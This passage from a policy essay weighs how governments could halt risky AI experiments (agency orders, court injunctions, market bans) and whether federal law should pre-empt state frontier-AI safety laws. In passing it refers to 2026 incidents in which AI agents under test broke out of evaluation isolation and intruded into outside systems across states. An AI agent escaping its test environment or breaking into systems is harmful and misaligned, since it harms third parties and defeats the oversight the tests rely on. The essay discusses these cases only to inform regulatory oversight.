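The main problem with giving any outside body the power to stop experiments is speed. Some of the 2026 incidents reached outsiders within about an hour, too fast for an official to intervene reliably. The power is more useful between runs. In early July, an agency that had received a prompt report could have stopped OpenAI from resuming its cyber evaluations until someone had tested the isolation.

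An agency order is the quickest form of outside power and the easiest to misuse. Officials may overreact to a frightening headline or punish a company that has annoyed the government. This worry is greatest with the Kill Switch Act, because it could apply to models that millions of people use. A narrower power to shut down one test environment would affect far fewer people, so it needs less caution.

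When the government needs a court injunction to stop an experiment, an independent judge reviews the case before the company has to stop. Anthropic's draft relies entirely on injunctions. Only the Commerce Department could seek one, from a federal judge in Washington, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. This strongly protects against political interference, but a judge would need evidence, and outsiders often have very little in the first days after an accident.

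The draft's threshold is also far too high for experiments. Suppose a ten-day pause would cost a lab $3 million, and continuing has a 5% chance of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $5 million, so the pause is worth ordering. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could not order it, because the possible damage is only a tenth of the required $1 billion. A threshold that high makes sense for taking a product away from its users, which costs much more than briefly halting a test. Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on the scale the draft requires.

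A market ban, like the one in the Senate draft, pressures a company by threatening its revenue. It can keep a dangerous product from the public, but a lab could comply and still continue the internal testing that caused the concern.

For experiments, a combination of agency orders and court review would work better. An agency could halt a named environment or series of tests for up to 14 days, and the operator could appeal to a court immediately. A longer halt would need a judge's approval. An outside inspector would confirm that the problem was fixed before the operator restarted. The 14-day limit would prevent open-ended holds like the one pathogen researchers faced in 2026.

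### Whether federal law should override the states

The US Constitution lets Congress override, or "pre-empt", state law. The Senate draft would pre-empt state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would pre-empt some of them, including rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An executive order has put state AI laws under federal scrutiny, but it does not pre-empt them by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. Federal agencies or the courts would have to act first.

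Three states have passed such laws so far, and the laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as having effectively created a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The remaining differences are manageable. For example, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the other two states give them 72 hours. A company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 versions of the same rule, and the burden would grow if 20 more states passed laws with different definitions of an incident.

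The argument for federal control of the experiments themselves is stronger. The agents in one test can break into systems in several states and countries, and the best evidence about a model may be classified. A federal agency can handle classified information and deal with foreign governments more easily than the California Office of Emergency Services. California accepted the case for uniform rules within the state by passing SB 53, which overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

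Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has had time to act and hasn't. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a California State Senate press release that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The Carnegie report makes the less partisan argument that California's law is an experiment in governance whose results could support thoughtful federal policy. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check. Carnegie discloses that some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives reports under the law. The argument is still a good one, because Congress would lose most of the evidence from these state laws if it overrode them now. California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

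The evidence may be disappointing because the definitions exclude so many of the incidents that matter. A federal law that covered every unauthorised intrusion by an agent would be worth having even if it replaced all three state laws. But a federal law that only let officials block releases could remove, without replacing, the one American reporting duty that already covers internal testing, so it would not be worth having.

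State statutes already contain a compromise. California's emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with California's. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois also requires equivalent outside audits. Congress could take the same approach by setting a national minimum and leaving stricter state rules in force. Companies would lose some uniformity, but a weak federal bill could do much less damage.
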